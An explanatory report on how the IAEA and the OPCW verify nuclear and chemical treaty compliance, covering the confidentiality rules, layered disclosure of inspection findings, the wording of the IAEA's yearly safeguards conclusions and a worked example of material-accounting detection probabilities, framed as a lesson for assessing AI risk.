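# Public conclusions from confidential data: verification reporting at the IAEA and the OPCW, and its use for AI risk

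## What do the IAEA and the OPCW verify, and why is the data confidential?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) are intergovernmental bodies that check whether states keep their promises not to make nuclear or chemical weapons. The IAEA was founded in 1957 and is based in Vienna. The OPCW opened in The Hague in 1997. Governments send the agencies reports on their reactors, laboratories, chemical plants and, in some cases, weapons stores, and the agencies send inspectors to check the reports. Most of what the inspectors learn stays confidential. The public receives a short conclusion that the inspectors found no violation, found one, or could not tell.

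Outsiders therefore have to take much on trust. The two agencies have worked this way for decades, and some of their conclusions have been sound, some wrong and some disputed. That record matters to people who want international assessments of AI risks, because private companies hold much of the evidence.

### What the two treaties require

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or Non-Proliferation Treaty, came into force in 1970 and has different rules for different members. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China, which had all tested nuclear weapons before 1967, count as nuclear-weapon states and promise not to help others acquire such weapons. Every other member promises not to acquire them and must accept IAEA checks, called safeguards, that nobody diverts its nuclear material to weapons. The treaty does not forbid nuclear power or uranium enrichment,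 a process that yields reactor fuel and can also yield the explosive material for a bomb. An enrichment plant is therefore usually lawful, so inspectors have to establish where its uranium goes.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, bans all members equally from developing, making, stockpiling or using chemical weapons. Any member that has them must destroy them. Many of the ingredients have ordinary uses, so the convention also covers civilian industry. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks and dyes but is also a precursor of mustard gas.

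That breadth makes chemical verification harder in some ways than nuclear verification. In *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, written while diplomats were still drafting the treaty, Greco (1991) pointed out that IAEA accounting covers only plutonium, thorium and uranium, whose radioactivity helps inspectors detect them. Chemical inspectors would need many kinds of equipment to detect a very large number of substances. Greco expected the chemical regime to be wider in scope and more intrusive than the nuclear one.

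### What states declare and what inspectors do

Verification begins with a declaration, which is a state's own report of its relevant materials, facilities and activities. On the nuclear side, the contents of the declaration depend on the agreements that the state has with the IAEA:

- A comprehensive safeguards agreement places all of a state's nuclear material in peaceful use under safeguards. Every non-nuclear-weapon member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty has to conclude one.
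- An additional protocol gives the IAEA more information, on matters such as research, uranium mining and nuclear-related trade, and opens more places to inspectors, sometimes at two hours' notice. Its purpose is to let the IAEA look for activity that a state has not declared.
- A small quantities protocol reduces safeguards duties for a state with little or no nuclear material. The original text, from 1974, suspends both the state's first report on its material and the IAEA's right to carry out checks there. A revised text from 2005 restores them.

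According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), 191 states had safeguards agreements in force at the end of June 2025, and 144 of them also had an additional protocol. Small quantities protocols applied in 99 states. Thirteen of those still used the original text, and the IAEA no longer draws yearly conclusions for them. Three members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had no comprehensive agreement in force at that date. Two of them, Guinea and Somalia, have since brought agreements into force, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

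A few states are exceptions. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and their safeguards agreements cover only particular facilities and materials. The five nuclear-weapon states accept safeguards voluntarily at selected facilities.

Nuclear inspectors work much like auditors. They compare a plant's records with the state's declaration, count and weigh containers, measure radiation and take samples for laboratory analysis. They also check that the building still matches the design the state supplied, in case someone has altered it to allow a different use. Between visits, cameras keep recording, and seals on containers and equipment show whether anyone has opened them. Where an additional protocol is in force, inspectors can also visit other buildings and wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material. The IAEA calls these visits complementary access.

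A state that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention declares any chemical weapons it holds and any factories that made them, and OPCW inspectors verify the destruction of the weapons. The state also reports each year on civilian plants that make or use certain chemicals above set amounts. The convention sorts these chemicals into three lists, or schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other substances with few peaceful uses, while Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk. At a civilian plant the inspectors check that the declaration is accurate and look for signs that someone is making Schedule 1 chemicals there. Separately, the OPCW investigates alleged uses of chemical weapons, and these investigations have produced its most contested findings.

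### The scale of the work

The IAEA's latest figures come from a video it showed at its safeguards symposium in November. In 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states and collected nearly 1,000 samples. It maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. For 2023, the IAEA reported 3,136 verifications, which took 14,302 days in the field, and 1,768 satellite images. The number of satellite images grew by more than half in two years, while the number of verifications fell slightly.

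The IAEA says it visited more than 1,300 sites in 2024, including "locations outside facilities", which hold only small amounts of nuclear material. CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts* lists about 2,500 IAEA staff, many of whom work on nuclear power, medicine or safety rather than inspections. It also lists 181 member states as of December 2025. More states than that have safeguards agreements, because a state can accept safeguards without joining the agency.

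The OPCW is smaller, with a staff of several hundred, and its membership reached 193 states in 2018. For most of its history, its largest task was watching its members destroy their chemical weapons. In July 2023 it confirmed that the last declared stockpile had been destroyed, bringing the total to 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent. Industry inspections now make up a larger share of its routine work. In the years before the COVID-19 pandemic, it conducted 241 inspections of civilian chemical sites a year.

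### Four reasons for secrecy

The most familiar reason for confidentiality is to protect commercial secrets. A company that makes thiodiglycol for the ink trade has to let its government declare how much it produced. Inspectors who visit the plant see its equipment and records, and may take samples. A competitor with the same information could estimate the plant's capacity and perhaps work out the process. The company would then lose market position because it complied with the treaty, even though it had done nothing wrong.

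Some inspection data would also help others make weapons. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor of the European uranium enrichment company Urenco. He took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which built its enrichment programme on them, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Khan was an employee, not an inspector, but IAEA inspectors routinely visit centrifuge plants, and a detailed public account of what they see there could reveal the knowledge that the treaty is meant to keep from spreading.

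Military security matters because inspections can reach bases and depots that have nothing to do with the banned weapons. Before the Chemical Weapons Convention existed, the United Kingdom tested this problem in four trial inspections at its own military facilities, giving inspectors access to a random selection of places within each site. As Greco reported, the British concluded that inspectors could do their job without learning what the hosts needed to hide, even where a site held nuclear weapons. The United Kingdom was not a neutral judge, since it was testing its own proposal on its own bases, but other countries' trials at ammunition depots supported the same conclusion. Nuclear-powered submarines are a current example of the problem because their fuel is nuclear material inside a warship. The IAEA is still consulting Australia, which plans to acquire such submarines, on how to apply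 safeguards to them.

Sovereignty is another reason for confidentiality. A government may object to foreigners collecting and publishing facts about its territory even when the facts have no commercial or military value. In 1988 the United Nations General Assembly endorsed 16 principles of verification, one of which was to avoid "unduly interfering with the internal affairs" of states. During the chemical weapons talks, the issue became most contentious over inspections on request, in which one state asks for an inspection of another. Some non-aligned countries opposed letting the accusing state send an observer along with the inspectors. Greco also saw a growing tendency in the United States administration to want a limited right to refuse such inspections.

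These reasons overlap, and a government can cite one when its real motive is another. Greco thought that the IAEA had handled confidential information well, with few cases of alleged staff misconduct, all minor, but warned that overly strict confidentiality rules would hamper the openness that confidence in a treaty depends on.

### Why the chemical industry's consent mattered

Private companies owned most of the plants that the Chemical Weapons Convention would cover. Governments were proposing to send international officials into these plants, and the owners' support helped a great deal.

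The use of chemical weapons in the Iran-Iraq war and better relations between Washington and Moscow had given the talks in Geneva new momentum. The main Western industry associations then chose to cooperate, declaring support for the treaty in principle but insisting on protection for confidential business information. Negotiators and industry began to meet regularly. At a conference in Canberra in September 1989, many associations offered to monitor and regulate themselves to advance the treaty. In June 1991 the major associations, representing companies that would face inspection, gave the negotiators joint proposals for verifying that civilian plants were not making weapons.

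The chemical industry did not get everything it asked for. The European industry federation, CEFIC, wanted a proposed class of extra inspections to cover only Schedule 1 chemicals, partly to avoid losing business information. Most Western governments thought such inspections would be ineffective unless they also covered Schedules 2 and 3, which include most of the chemicals traded commercially. Industry also strongly supported detailed agreements, negotiated in advance for each plant, on what inspectors could see and how they would treat it. These agreements were meant to protect secrets, but Sweden objected to their cost and added that they would require the secretariat, the OPCW's permanent staff, to store detailed information about each plant.

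In 1989 France proposed a separate annex on confidentiality for the treaty, and the finished convention has one. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* covers both civil and military sites and provides for agreements on individual facilities of the kind industry wanted. Greco argued that industry's involvement could build the domestic support each government would need for the treaty. This seems right, although Greco was writing before the treaty existed. The paper is good evidence of what the companies asked for, but weaker evidence of what they would have done if the negotiators had refused.

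### Who sees what

Both agencies deal with these pressures by giving different audiences different amounts of detail about the same finding, with the public receiving least. A convenient name for this is layered disclosure. Greco described an early draft of it, in an appendix to the 1991 treaty text, which sorted information into four categories:

1. information for public use;
2. information for member states only;
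3. information for the secretariat only;
4. information that must not leave the inspected facility.

The OPCW later adopted different classification levels, but the draft is still a good guide to the four audiences at both agencies.

The inspected state and the inspectors see the most because they are on site. Some documents are never shared with anyone else. The OPCW's annex says that photographs and plans that inspectors need only for one facility may be kept locked up there. Agreements on how to carry out inspections can also be confidential. The IAEA (2025) did not publish the arrangement it signed with Iran in Cairo that September, three months after attacks on Iranian nuclear sites had halted inspections. Its Director General, Rafael Grossi, told the Board of Governors, the 35-state body that oversees the agency, that a "safeguards implementing document" was not public, and described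 the arrangement in general terms.

The wider secretariat includes the analysts and managers who turn inspection results into a judgement, but they do not all have the same access to information. The IAEA assigns each state to an evaluation group, whose staff assess all the relevant information about it. The OPCW gives confidential information only to staff who need it, and as far as possible in a form that does not identify the plant.

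The agencies differ in what they share with member governments. The OPCW routinely gives every member the declarations of all the others. The IAEA does not, and its members rely mainly on the secretariat's reports. The press can obtain those reports before their official release. *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (Liechtenstein, 2026), an Associated Press article, described a confidential IAEA report on Iran on 4 June, the day the news agency saw it. The IAEA had told its members that it could not give the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile. The IAEA (2026) lifted the restriction on its report on 10 June, so in this case the public officially gained access less than a week after the governments.

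For most states the public gets much less than that. Its main source is the Safeguards Statement, a short set of yearly conclusions that the IAEA takes from a longer report to its members, the Safeguards Implementation Report. The Board discussed the report for 2025 in June 2026, and some governments published their speeches, which revealed a few of the findings. The European Union, for instance, mentioned that the IAEA had been unable to draw a conclusion about material at several Iranian facilities. In a speech to the Board on 9 June, Australia asked for the public release of the Statement and its background and summary, but not of the full report (Australian Embassy in Vienna, *Agenda item 5(c)*, 2026).

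## What may the IAEA publish, and who decides?

Australia had to ask for the release of the yearly Statement because the IAEA's secretariat has no general power to publish what it learns from safeguards. The agency's agreements with states generally require secrecy, with a few exceptions. Publishing under any of these exceptions requires a decision by the Board of Governors and usually the inspected state's consent.

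### The rules on secrecy

The oldest rule, in the IAEA's Statute (the treaty that created the agency), applies to individual staff members, while later rules apply to the agency as a whole. The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints two of these later rules, which diplomats know by the numbers of the information circulars (INFCIRC) that contain them.

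| Text | What it forbids | What it allows | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Statute, Article VII (1957) | Staff may not disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information that they learn through their work | No specific exceptions, although staff still have to carry out their duties to the agency | The article has no consent procedure |
| Safeguards document of 1965 (INFCIRC/66), paragraphs 13 and 14 | Staff may not disclose secrets, and the agency may not publish or pass on anything it learns through safeguards | Specific information for the Board and for staff who need it; published lists, in summary form, of items under safeguards; additional published information | The Board for the lists; the Board and all states directly concerned for additional information |
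| Model comprehensive safeguards agreement of 1972 (INFCIRC/153), paragraph 5 | The agency may not publish or pass on anything it learns through the agreement | Specific information for the Board and for staff who need it; published summaries about nuclear material under safeguards | The Board and the states directly concerned, for any publication |
| Model additional protocol of 1997, Article 15 | The agency must protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets and other confidential information | No exceptions of its own; those in the state's safeguards agreement still apply | The Board approves the agency's system of protection and reviews it periodically |

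INFCIRC/66 is the older system, and its provisions bind a state only if that state's agreement includes them. The agreements with India, Israel and Pakistan are still based on it. INFCIRC/153 is the model for the comprehensive agreements that most other states have, so its paragraph 5 matters most in practice.

Paragraph 5 is also stricter than the 1965 text, which let the Board publish a summarised list of safeguarded items on its own authority, and almost anything else with the consent of the states concerned. The 1972 text lets the Board publish only summarised information about nuclear material, and only if the states directly concerned agree, so a government can stop the IAEA from publishing even a summary of its uranium holdings.

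The secretariat may give the Board specific information about a state only to the extent necessary for the agency to do its job, so the Board has no automatic right to the inspectors' files.

Some information never reaches the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna. Paragraph 8 of the model agreement lets a state keep especially sensitive design information on its own premises, as long as inspectors can return to examine it. Paragraph 14 lets a state withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a military use other than weapons, such as submarine propulsion. The agency learns the amount and composition of the material outside safeguards, but it is not entitled to classified knowledge of the military activity. Any arrangement for Australia's planned submarines would come under paragraph 14.

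Inspectors may see more sensitive information under an additional protocol, so Article 15 of the protocol requires the IAEA to have rules for handling it, confidentiality terms in staff contracts and a procedure for suspected breaches.

These restrictions bind the agency, but the inspected state may still publish information about itself, as Japan does. *国際原子力機関（IAEA）による「2019年版保障措置声明」の公表について* (2020), a notice from Japan's Nuclear Material Control Center (核物質管理センター), mentions that staff of the national nuclear regulator presented a report on 28 May 2020 about the 2019 safeguards work in Japan. They did so before the IAEA had released its own conclusions for that year, and the regulator put the report on its website.

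The Safeguards Statement fits these rules a little awkwardly, because it contains conclusions about more than 180 states but the secretariat asks only the Board for permission to release it. The most likely explanation is that paragraph 5 protects information the agency obtains from states, while the Statement consists of the agency's own judgements, although paragraph 5 does not make that distinction explicitly.

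### How a yearly report reaches the public

The report for 2019 is a good example because both the restricted and the public versions are available. The secretariat finishes reviewing its evaluations of individual states in the first three months of the following year, then writes a single report for the Board. The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020) is dated 29 April 2020 and marked "For official use only" and "Restricted Distribution".

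On the cover page, the secretariat asks the Board to take note of the whole report and to authorise the release of the Safeguards Statement and of a section called "Background to the Safeguards Statement and Summary". The secretariat made the same two requests in *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2014* (2015) and *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019), so by 2020 this was routine.

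In diplomatic usage, to "take note" of a report means to acknowledge it without endorsing it. The conclusions therefore remain the secretariat's own, and it is not asking the Board to approve or amend them. The Board's main power at this stage is to decide what the public may read.

Governments also receive an oral explanation. In its *Statement delivered by the Delegation of the Republic of Azerbaijan* (2020), given to the Board on 17 June, the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of developing countries, thanked the secretariat for a technical briefing on the report. The IAEA then published the Statement on its website, and by 1 July the Japanese regulator's staff were reporting on it to their commissioners.

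The full report had been circulating outside the agency for five weeks when the Board met. A legal blog announced on 12 May that it had a copy, in a post titled *2019 IAEA Safeguards Implementation Report* (Arms Control Law, 2020). The blogger credited a friend who favoured transparency. The leak allows outsiders to compare the two versions.

Australia's request of June 2026 belongs to the Board stage of the same procedure. It covered the same two parts the secretariat had proposed for release in earlier years. The Australian Embassy in Vienna published the text with this request in square brackets, which speechwriters often use for passages the speaker may leave out. The request was a formality in any case, since Australia was supporting the usual practice.

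### What the public did not see for 2019

The restricted report for 2019 has seven parts, A to G, and two appendices. The secretariat proposed releasing only Parts A and B, which take up the first 21 of more than 90 pages.

Part A is the Statement, which is just over a page long. Part B explains the method, lists the states in each category and briefly discusses Iran, Syria and North Korea. The table below compares these two parts with the rest of the report.

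| Subject | Parts A and B, proposed for release | The rest of the report |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusions | A conclusion for each category of state, with the names of the states | The same conclusions, with notes on some individual cases |
| Libya | Listed among states with a weaker conclusion than the year before | The reason for the change |
| Ukraine | Listed among states with the strongest conclusion | A planned check in Sevastopol that did not take place |
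| Japan | Listed among states with the strongest conclusion | Progress at Fukushima Daiichi, where inspectors had re-verified about 83% of the nuclear material but could not reach the material in three damaged reactors |
| Inspections | Worldwide totals | Figures for each state |
| Nuclear material | A worldwide total | Amounts by type of material and group of states |
| Difficulties | A general description | Detailed counts, mostly without names |
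| Resources | Budget and spending | Staffing, training and the estimated cost of safeguards by state |
| Neptunium and americium, two other elements that could be used in weapons | Nothing | The results of a voluntary monitoring scheme |

Libya lost the broader conclusion, the IAEA's strongest yearly finding, in 2019. Part B shows this only through a fall in the number of states with the broader conclusion, from 70 to 69, and Libya's appearance in a different list. In the report as the Board received it, a number beside Libya's name refers to a footnote in Part C, which explains that the IAEA could not verify what Libya had told it about nuclear material at one location. An appendix adds that the IAEA carried out no inspections in Libya that year, although the country had two facilities under safeguards.

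The omission about Ukraine is more serious, because nothing in Part B hints at it. Inspectors did not carry out a planned check at a research reactor and a related nuclear assembly in Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea, where there was declared nuclear material. The IAEA still drew the broader conclusion for Ukraine, on the grounds that nothing in its other information raised a proliferation concern. That may have been a reasonable judgement, since Ukraine had 38 facilities under safeguards and inspectors carried out 39 inspections there. But someone who read only Parts A and B could not know that the IAEA had needed to make that judgement.

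Part D describes problems that states caused for inspectors, and here the secretariat withheld names even from member governments. Among its findings for 2019 were these:

- Three states kept inspectors out of certain areas inside declared facilities. The IAEA therefore could not verify that these facilities held no undeclared nuclear material. It resolved one of the cases during the year.
- Five other states failed to provide timely access, or the equipment or services that inspectors needed.
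- About a tenth of states caused problems over visas. About a fifth restricted the inspectors they would accept or took a long time to accept them.
- The IAEA needed extra effort to get answers or support from 21 states when it had questions, including questions about whether their declarations were correct and complete.
- In 21 accounting areas at nuclear facilities, operators' measurements or bookkeeping were poor enough to produce statistically significant discrepancies. The IAEA found no sign that anyone had diverted material.

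Part B condenses most of this into a few paragraphs. It says that problems with information, access, technical systems and cooperation affected "some" national authorities, and that the IAEA found no indication of a proliferation concern. Governments also learn that three states closed off parts of their facilities, but the public does not.

Governments can sometimes work out the missing names. According to Part D, in 2019, 23 states with an additional protocol submitted none of the declarations it requires. An appendix lists the number of declarations from each state, and the number is zero for 24 states. Most are small countries with little or no nuclear material. The appendix does not list refusals of access, so it does not reveal which three states kept inspectors out.

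The figures for individual states also show where the IAEA concentrated its work. It carried out 432 inspections in Iran, about a fifth of the world total, although Iran had only 21 facilities under safeguards. Japan, with 125 facilities, received 279 inspections. The secretariat reported quantities of nuclear material only for groups of states, but one group consisted of just Jordan and Turkey, so its total came close to revealing national figures.

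Detailed figures can also change how a public statement reads. In the IAEA's news item on its conclusions for 2019, Massimo Aparo, the head of the safeguards department, said that the total number of nuclear facilities and other locations under safeguards had continued to increase. The total did rise, from 1,314 to 1,324. But the appendix shows that the number of facilities fell from 721 to 717, the first fall in ten years, and that all the growth came from minor locations outside facilities.

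The detail can also help to correct outsiders' mistakes. In *IAEA Nuclear Oversight Grew in 2019*, an article for the Arms Control Association (a research and advocacy group in Washington), Davenport (2020) wrote that the amount of nuclear material under safeguards had grown by over 8 percent in a year. But the appendix gives an increase of 1.7 percent, from 212,814 to 216,448 "significant quantities". A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive.

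Commercial secrecy and the danger of spreading weapons knowledge explain only some of these omissions. Publishing the number of states that delayed visas, or the fact that inspectors missed a visit to Sevastopol, would do little to help a competitor or a weapons designer. A more likely reason is that governments, which make up the Board, would rather not have their shortcomings discussed in public. The members' own version has also become less detailed. FDD (2017), a think tank in Washington, complained that since 2010 that version had left out information on how well the IAEA verified material directly usable in weapons.

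### Reports on single countries

The IAEA writes separate reports on a few countries whose nuclear activities cause particular concern. In 2019, for example, it sent the Board four quarterly reports on Iran and six shorter updates. It sent these to the United Nations Security Council at the same time, because the Council had endorsed the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. It sent its yearly report on North Korea to the Board and the General Conference, the annual meeting of all IAEA members, and a report on Syria to the Board.

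The Board can request such a report and specify what it should cover. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) followed a Board request for a "comprehensive and updated assessment" of whether Iran had undeclared nuclear material, past or present. The Board also asked for a full account of Iran's cooperation with the agency and set a deadline of spring 2025.

A country report normally begins as a restricted document. The Board makes it public by removing the restriction, which the agency calls derestriction. According to a note on the first page of a report on Libya (IAEA, 2004), the Board derestricted it at its meeting of 18 September 2004. The report covers matters such as traces of enriched uranium on Libyan centrifuge equipment and the history of the country's nuclear weapons work. The Iran report of June 2026 is a recent example.

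Derestricting a document makes all of it public, whereas the yearly procedure releases only the first two parts of a report. The public can therefore learn more about a country under suspicion than about one in good standing. For example, anyone could read about contamination on particular pieces of Libyan equipment in 2004, but the missed check in Ukraine in 2019 appeared only in the restricted part of the yearly report.

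Some findings from country reports also reach the public through the yearly Background section. The section for 2019 repeats the IAEA's assessment that a building destroyed at Dair Alzour in Syria was very likely a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. It also describes what satellite images showed at North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear site, which inspectors could not visit.

The legal basis for releasing full country reports is less clear than the practice. Paragraph 5 allows the secretariat to give the Board specific information about a state, but the only information it expressly allows the Board to publish is a summary about nuclear material, with the state's consent. A derestricted report can contain much more. One possible defence is that the report is the Board's own document, so the Board may decide who reads it. An objecting state could reply that the Board is part of the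 agency, and that paragraph 5 forbids the agency from publishing what it learned from inspections.

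## How does the IAEA reach its yearly conclusions, and what do they mean?

Each year, the IAEA secretariat decides what to write about each of about 190 states in its Safeguards Statement before the Board can release it. For most states, it chooses one of a handful of standard sentences. Small differences in wording between these sentences show how much the agency was able to check.

### What the agency knows about a state

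Much of the information comes from the state itself. A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement has to keep accounts of its nuclear material and report to the IAEA what it holds, what has arrived and what has left. The safeguards textbook *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation* (Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues, 2019) calls this accounting "a fundamental safeguards measure". Inspectors audit the accounts on their visits.

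Environmental samples, which inspectors take by wiping surfaces, can reveal activity that is missing from the accounts. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. If a state said that a plant had never enriched uranium beyond 5%, a particle found there enriched to 60% would be evidence against the statement, even if the operator had since removed the equipment. It would not prove the statement false, because the particle could have arrived on second-hand machinery.

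Commercial satellite images help where inspectors cannot go, but they show only the outside of a building. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the Director General's June report on Iran, gives an example from February 2026, when the agency told Iran that images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium. The images did not show what the vehicles were carrying, so the agency asked to inspect the tunnels, but Iran did not agree.

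The agency also studies public sources such as scientific papers, trade figures, company websites and the press. In 2021 Iran stopped sending early design information about new nuclear facilities, so the agency has followed Iran's reactor plans partly through the website of the country's atomic energy organisation.

Other governments also give the IAEA information, including intelligence. This is the most disputed source. The government that supplies it may be a rival of the state in question, and may not let the IAEA show that state the original documents.

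### How the secretariat evaluates a state

The evaluation group for each state brings this information together. It also plans the checks, so it has to decide in advance what kinds of violation to look for. In its 2025 report to the General Conference, the IAEA described the current method:

1. The group works out the technically possible ways in which the state could obtain material for a weapon. The agency calls these acquisition paths. One path might begin with diverting spent fuel from a declared reactor and end with separating the plutonium in a secret plant.
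2. It estimates how long the state would need to complete each path. A path counts as near term if it would take two years or less, medium term if it would take two to five years, and long term if it would take more.
3. It sets a goal for detecting each path. Short paths and those that involve the most sensitive material or processes get higher goals.
4. It sets targets for detecting the individual steps on each path.
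5. It chooses the inspections and other checks that should meet these targets, and decides how often to carry them out.

In the spent fuel example, the IAEA could monitor the fuel with cameras and seals, and use satellite images and visits to undeclared sites to look for the secret plant. It would need to detect only one of the two steps to uncover the plan.

The result is an internal document called a state-level approach. Several levels of senior managers and a departmental committee review it before the head of the safeguards department approves it. By mid-2025 the IAEA had applied this version of the method to 45 states, all with the broader conclusion, and was still adapting the method for others.

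During the year the group compares the results of the checks with everything else it knows about the state. If something does not fit, the agency can ask the state for an explanation, take more samples or request access to another site. The group, whose members all work for the secretariat, writes up its findings in an evaluation report. The secretariat reviews the report internally and puts the conclusion into its yearly report to the Board.

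In the *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), the IAEA secretariat told the Board that its aim was "credible assurance", because absolute assurance is not possible.

### The standard conclusions

In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and drew conclusions for 175 of them. The table shows the different outcomes.

| Agreements in force | Conclusion for 2024 | States | Evidence needed | What it leaves unsaid |
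|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and additional protocol, evaluation complete | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities (the broader conclusion) | 75 | No sign that anyone diverted declared material, and no sign of undeclared material or activities | How likely the checks were to find a violation |
| Comprehensive agreement and additional protocol, evaluation still open | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 61 | No sign that anyone diverted declared material | Whether the state has undeclared material, and why the evaluation is still open |
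| Comprehensive agreement, no additional protocol | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 31 | No sign that anyone diverted declared material | Whether the state has undeclared material |
| Comprehensive agreement with the original small quantities protocol | None | 15 | The agency has no right to carry out the necessary checks | Whether the state has any nuclear material, and how it uses it |
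| Agreement on specific items (India, Israel and Pakistan) | The material, facilities and other items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities | 3 | No sign that anyone diverted or misused those items | Everything else in the country, including any weapons programme |
| Voluntary agreement (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) | Material under safeguards in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or left safeguards as the agreement allows | 5 | No sign that anyone diverted that material or withdrew it improperly | All other material, including material in weapons |

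The first two rows add up to 136 states, but 137 had both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol. The remaining state must be among the 15 with an original small quantities protocol, so an additional protocol does not guarantee a conclusion. The table omits the three members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that had no comprehensive agreement in force at the end of 2024. The IAEA could draw no conclusion for them either.

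The main thing to look for in a conclusion is whether it covers "all" nuclear material or "declared" nuclear material. A conclusion about declared material covers only what the state has told the agency about. A government with a secret enrichment plant could correctly receive that conclusion if it had not diverted any of its declared material.

The 31 states without an additional protocol get a weaker conclusion because the IAEA has less power to look for undeclared material there, not because they have promised less. For every state with a comprehensive agreement, the secretariat's objectives include detecting undeclared material anywhere in the country. An additional protocol gives inspectors more information and access but, as the IAEA told the Board in 2014, does not change the scope of the agreement.

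The 61 states whose evaluations were still open are in different situations. Some have only recently brought an additional protocol into force, and the agency needs time to understand their nuclear activities. Others had the broader conclusion and lost it, as Libya did in 2019. Readers cannot tell from the total how many states are new to the process and how many have unanswered questions.

The IAEA declines to draw conclusions for 15 states under a general rule, which implies no suspicion of any of them. It used to draw conclusions for such states but has since decided that such conclusions would not be credible. The rule has also covered some larger countries. Saudi Arabia, which plans to build nuclear power stations, kept its original protocol until 2024. Bolivia also gave up its original protocol that year, while Fiji, Mongolia, Oman and Sierra Leone adopted the revised text.

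The main counts for 2025 come from government speeches. According to the European Union, the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 states, as in 2024, and was still evaluating 63 others that had both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol. The European Union gave no figures for the other categories, but the list of agreements in force narrows them down. In mid-2025, another 45 states had a comprehensive agreement without an additional protocol. Excluding Iran, a special case, and the 13 states that still had the original small quantities protocol leaves about 30 that could have received the ordinary conclusion on declared material.

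### What follows from a broader conclusion

The broader conclusion brings a state prestige and also allows the IAEA to apply "integrated safeguards", a combination of measures that usually involves fewer routine inspections. The reasoning is that diverted spent fuel is of little use to a state without a secret plant to process it, so the agency can watch the fuel less closely if it is confident that no such plant exists.

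In later years, the strongest conclusion can therefore rest on fewer routine inspections than a weaker one. This is sensible if the first broader conclusion was right, but if it was wrong, the agency would have reduced its checks on declared material in the country where they were most needed, and would depend on its other sources to discover the mistake.

States treat the conclusion as an endorsement. The United Arab Emirates received it for 2025, the fourth year in a row, and its nuclear regulator presented this as proof of the country's commitment to transparency. Rasheed (2026), in *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?*, explained that all declared material remained in peaceful use, with no indication of undeclared material or activities. This careful paraphrase is in one respect more cautious than the IAEA's own sentence, because "no indication" describes what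 inspectors found. To go from that to the IAEA's statement about what happened in the country, that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities", the secretariat has to assume that its checks would probably have found a violation if there had been one.

### Why the same words can rest on different evidence

A simple calculation shows how much that assumption can vary. At a plant that handles plutonium as a powder or in solution, nobody can count it item by item, so the operator has to measure it. From time to time the operator closes the books and calculates the *material unaccounted for*, or MUF:

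MUF = opening stock + material received − material shipped − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg, ships 280 kg and measures 117 kg at the end. Its MUF is 3 kg, but this does not mean that someone has taken 3 kg. Each of the four figures contains some measurement error, so even if no plutonium has been taken, the MUF will almost never be exactly zero, and will sometimes be negative, as if the plant had gained plutonium.

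Inspectors therefore need a threshold above which they investigate. They will waste time on plants that have diverted nothing if the threshold is too low, and may miss a diversion if it is too high. They most need to detect the diversion of a significant quantity, which the IAEA sets at 8 kg for plutonium.

Assume that the errors in MUF follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation of σ kilograms. If inspectors investigate whenever MUF is above 1.645σ, an honest plant has a 5% chance of setting off a false alarm. If someone diverts 8 kg, the expected MUF rises from zero to 8 kg, and the probability of an alarm is:

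P(detection) = Φ(8/σ − 1.645)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, the number 1.645 becomes 2.326. The table applies the formula to three invented plants.

| Measurement error (σ) | Threshold with 5% false alarms | Chance of detecting 8 kg | Threshold with 1% false alarms | Chance of detecting 8 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kg | 3.3 kg | 0.99 | 4.7 kg | 0.95 |
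| 4 kg | 6.6 kg | 0.64 | 9.3 kg | 0.37 |
| 80 kg | 132 kg | 0.06 | 186 kg | 0.01 |

With a 5% false-alarm rate, inspectors would almost certainly notice the loss of 8 kg at the first plant, but would miss it more than a third of the time at the second. If neither plant set off an alarm and nothing else looked wrong, the IAEA would have found no indication of diversion at either. It could then publish the same sentence about both countries, and readers could not tell which plant it had checked more effectively.

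The third plant is twenty times as large as the second and measures its plutonium with the same percentage error. A diversion of 8 kg there is barely more likely to set off an alarm than no diversion. Accounting alone cannot reliably detect the loss of a significant quantity at a plant this size, so inspectors have to rely more on cameras, seals, checks on the plant's design and more frequent measurements.

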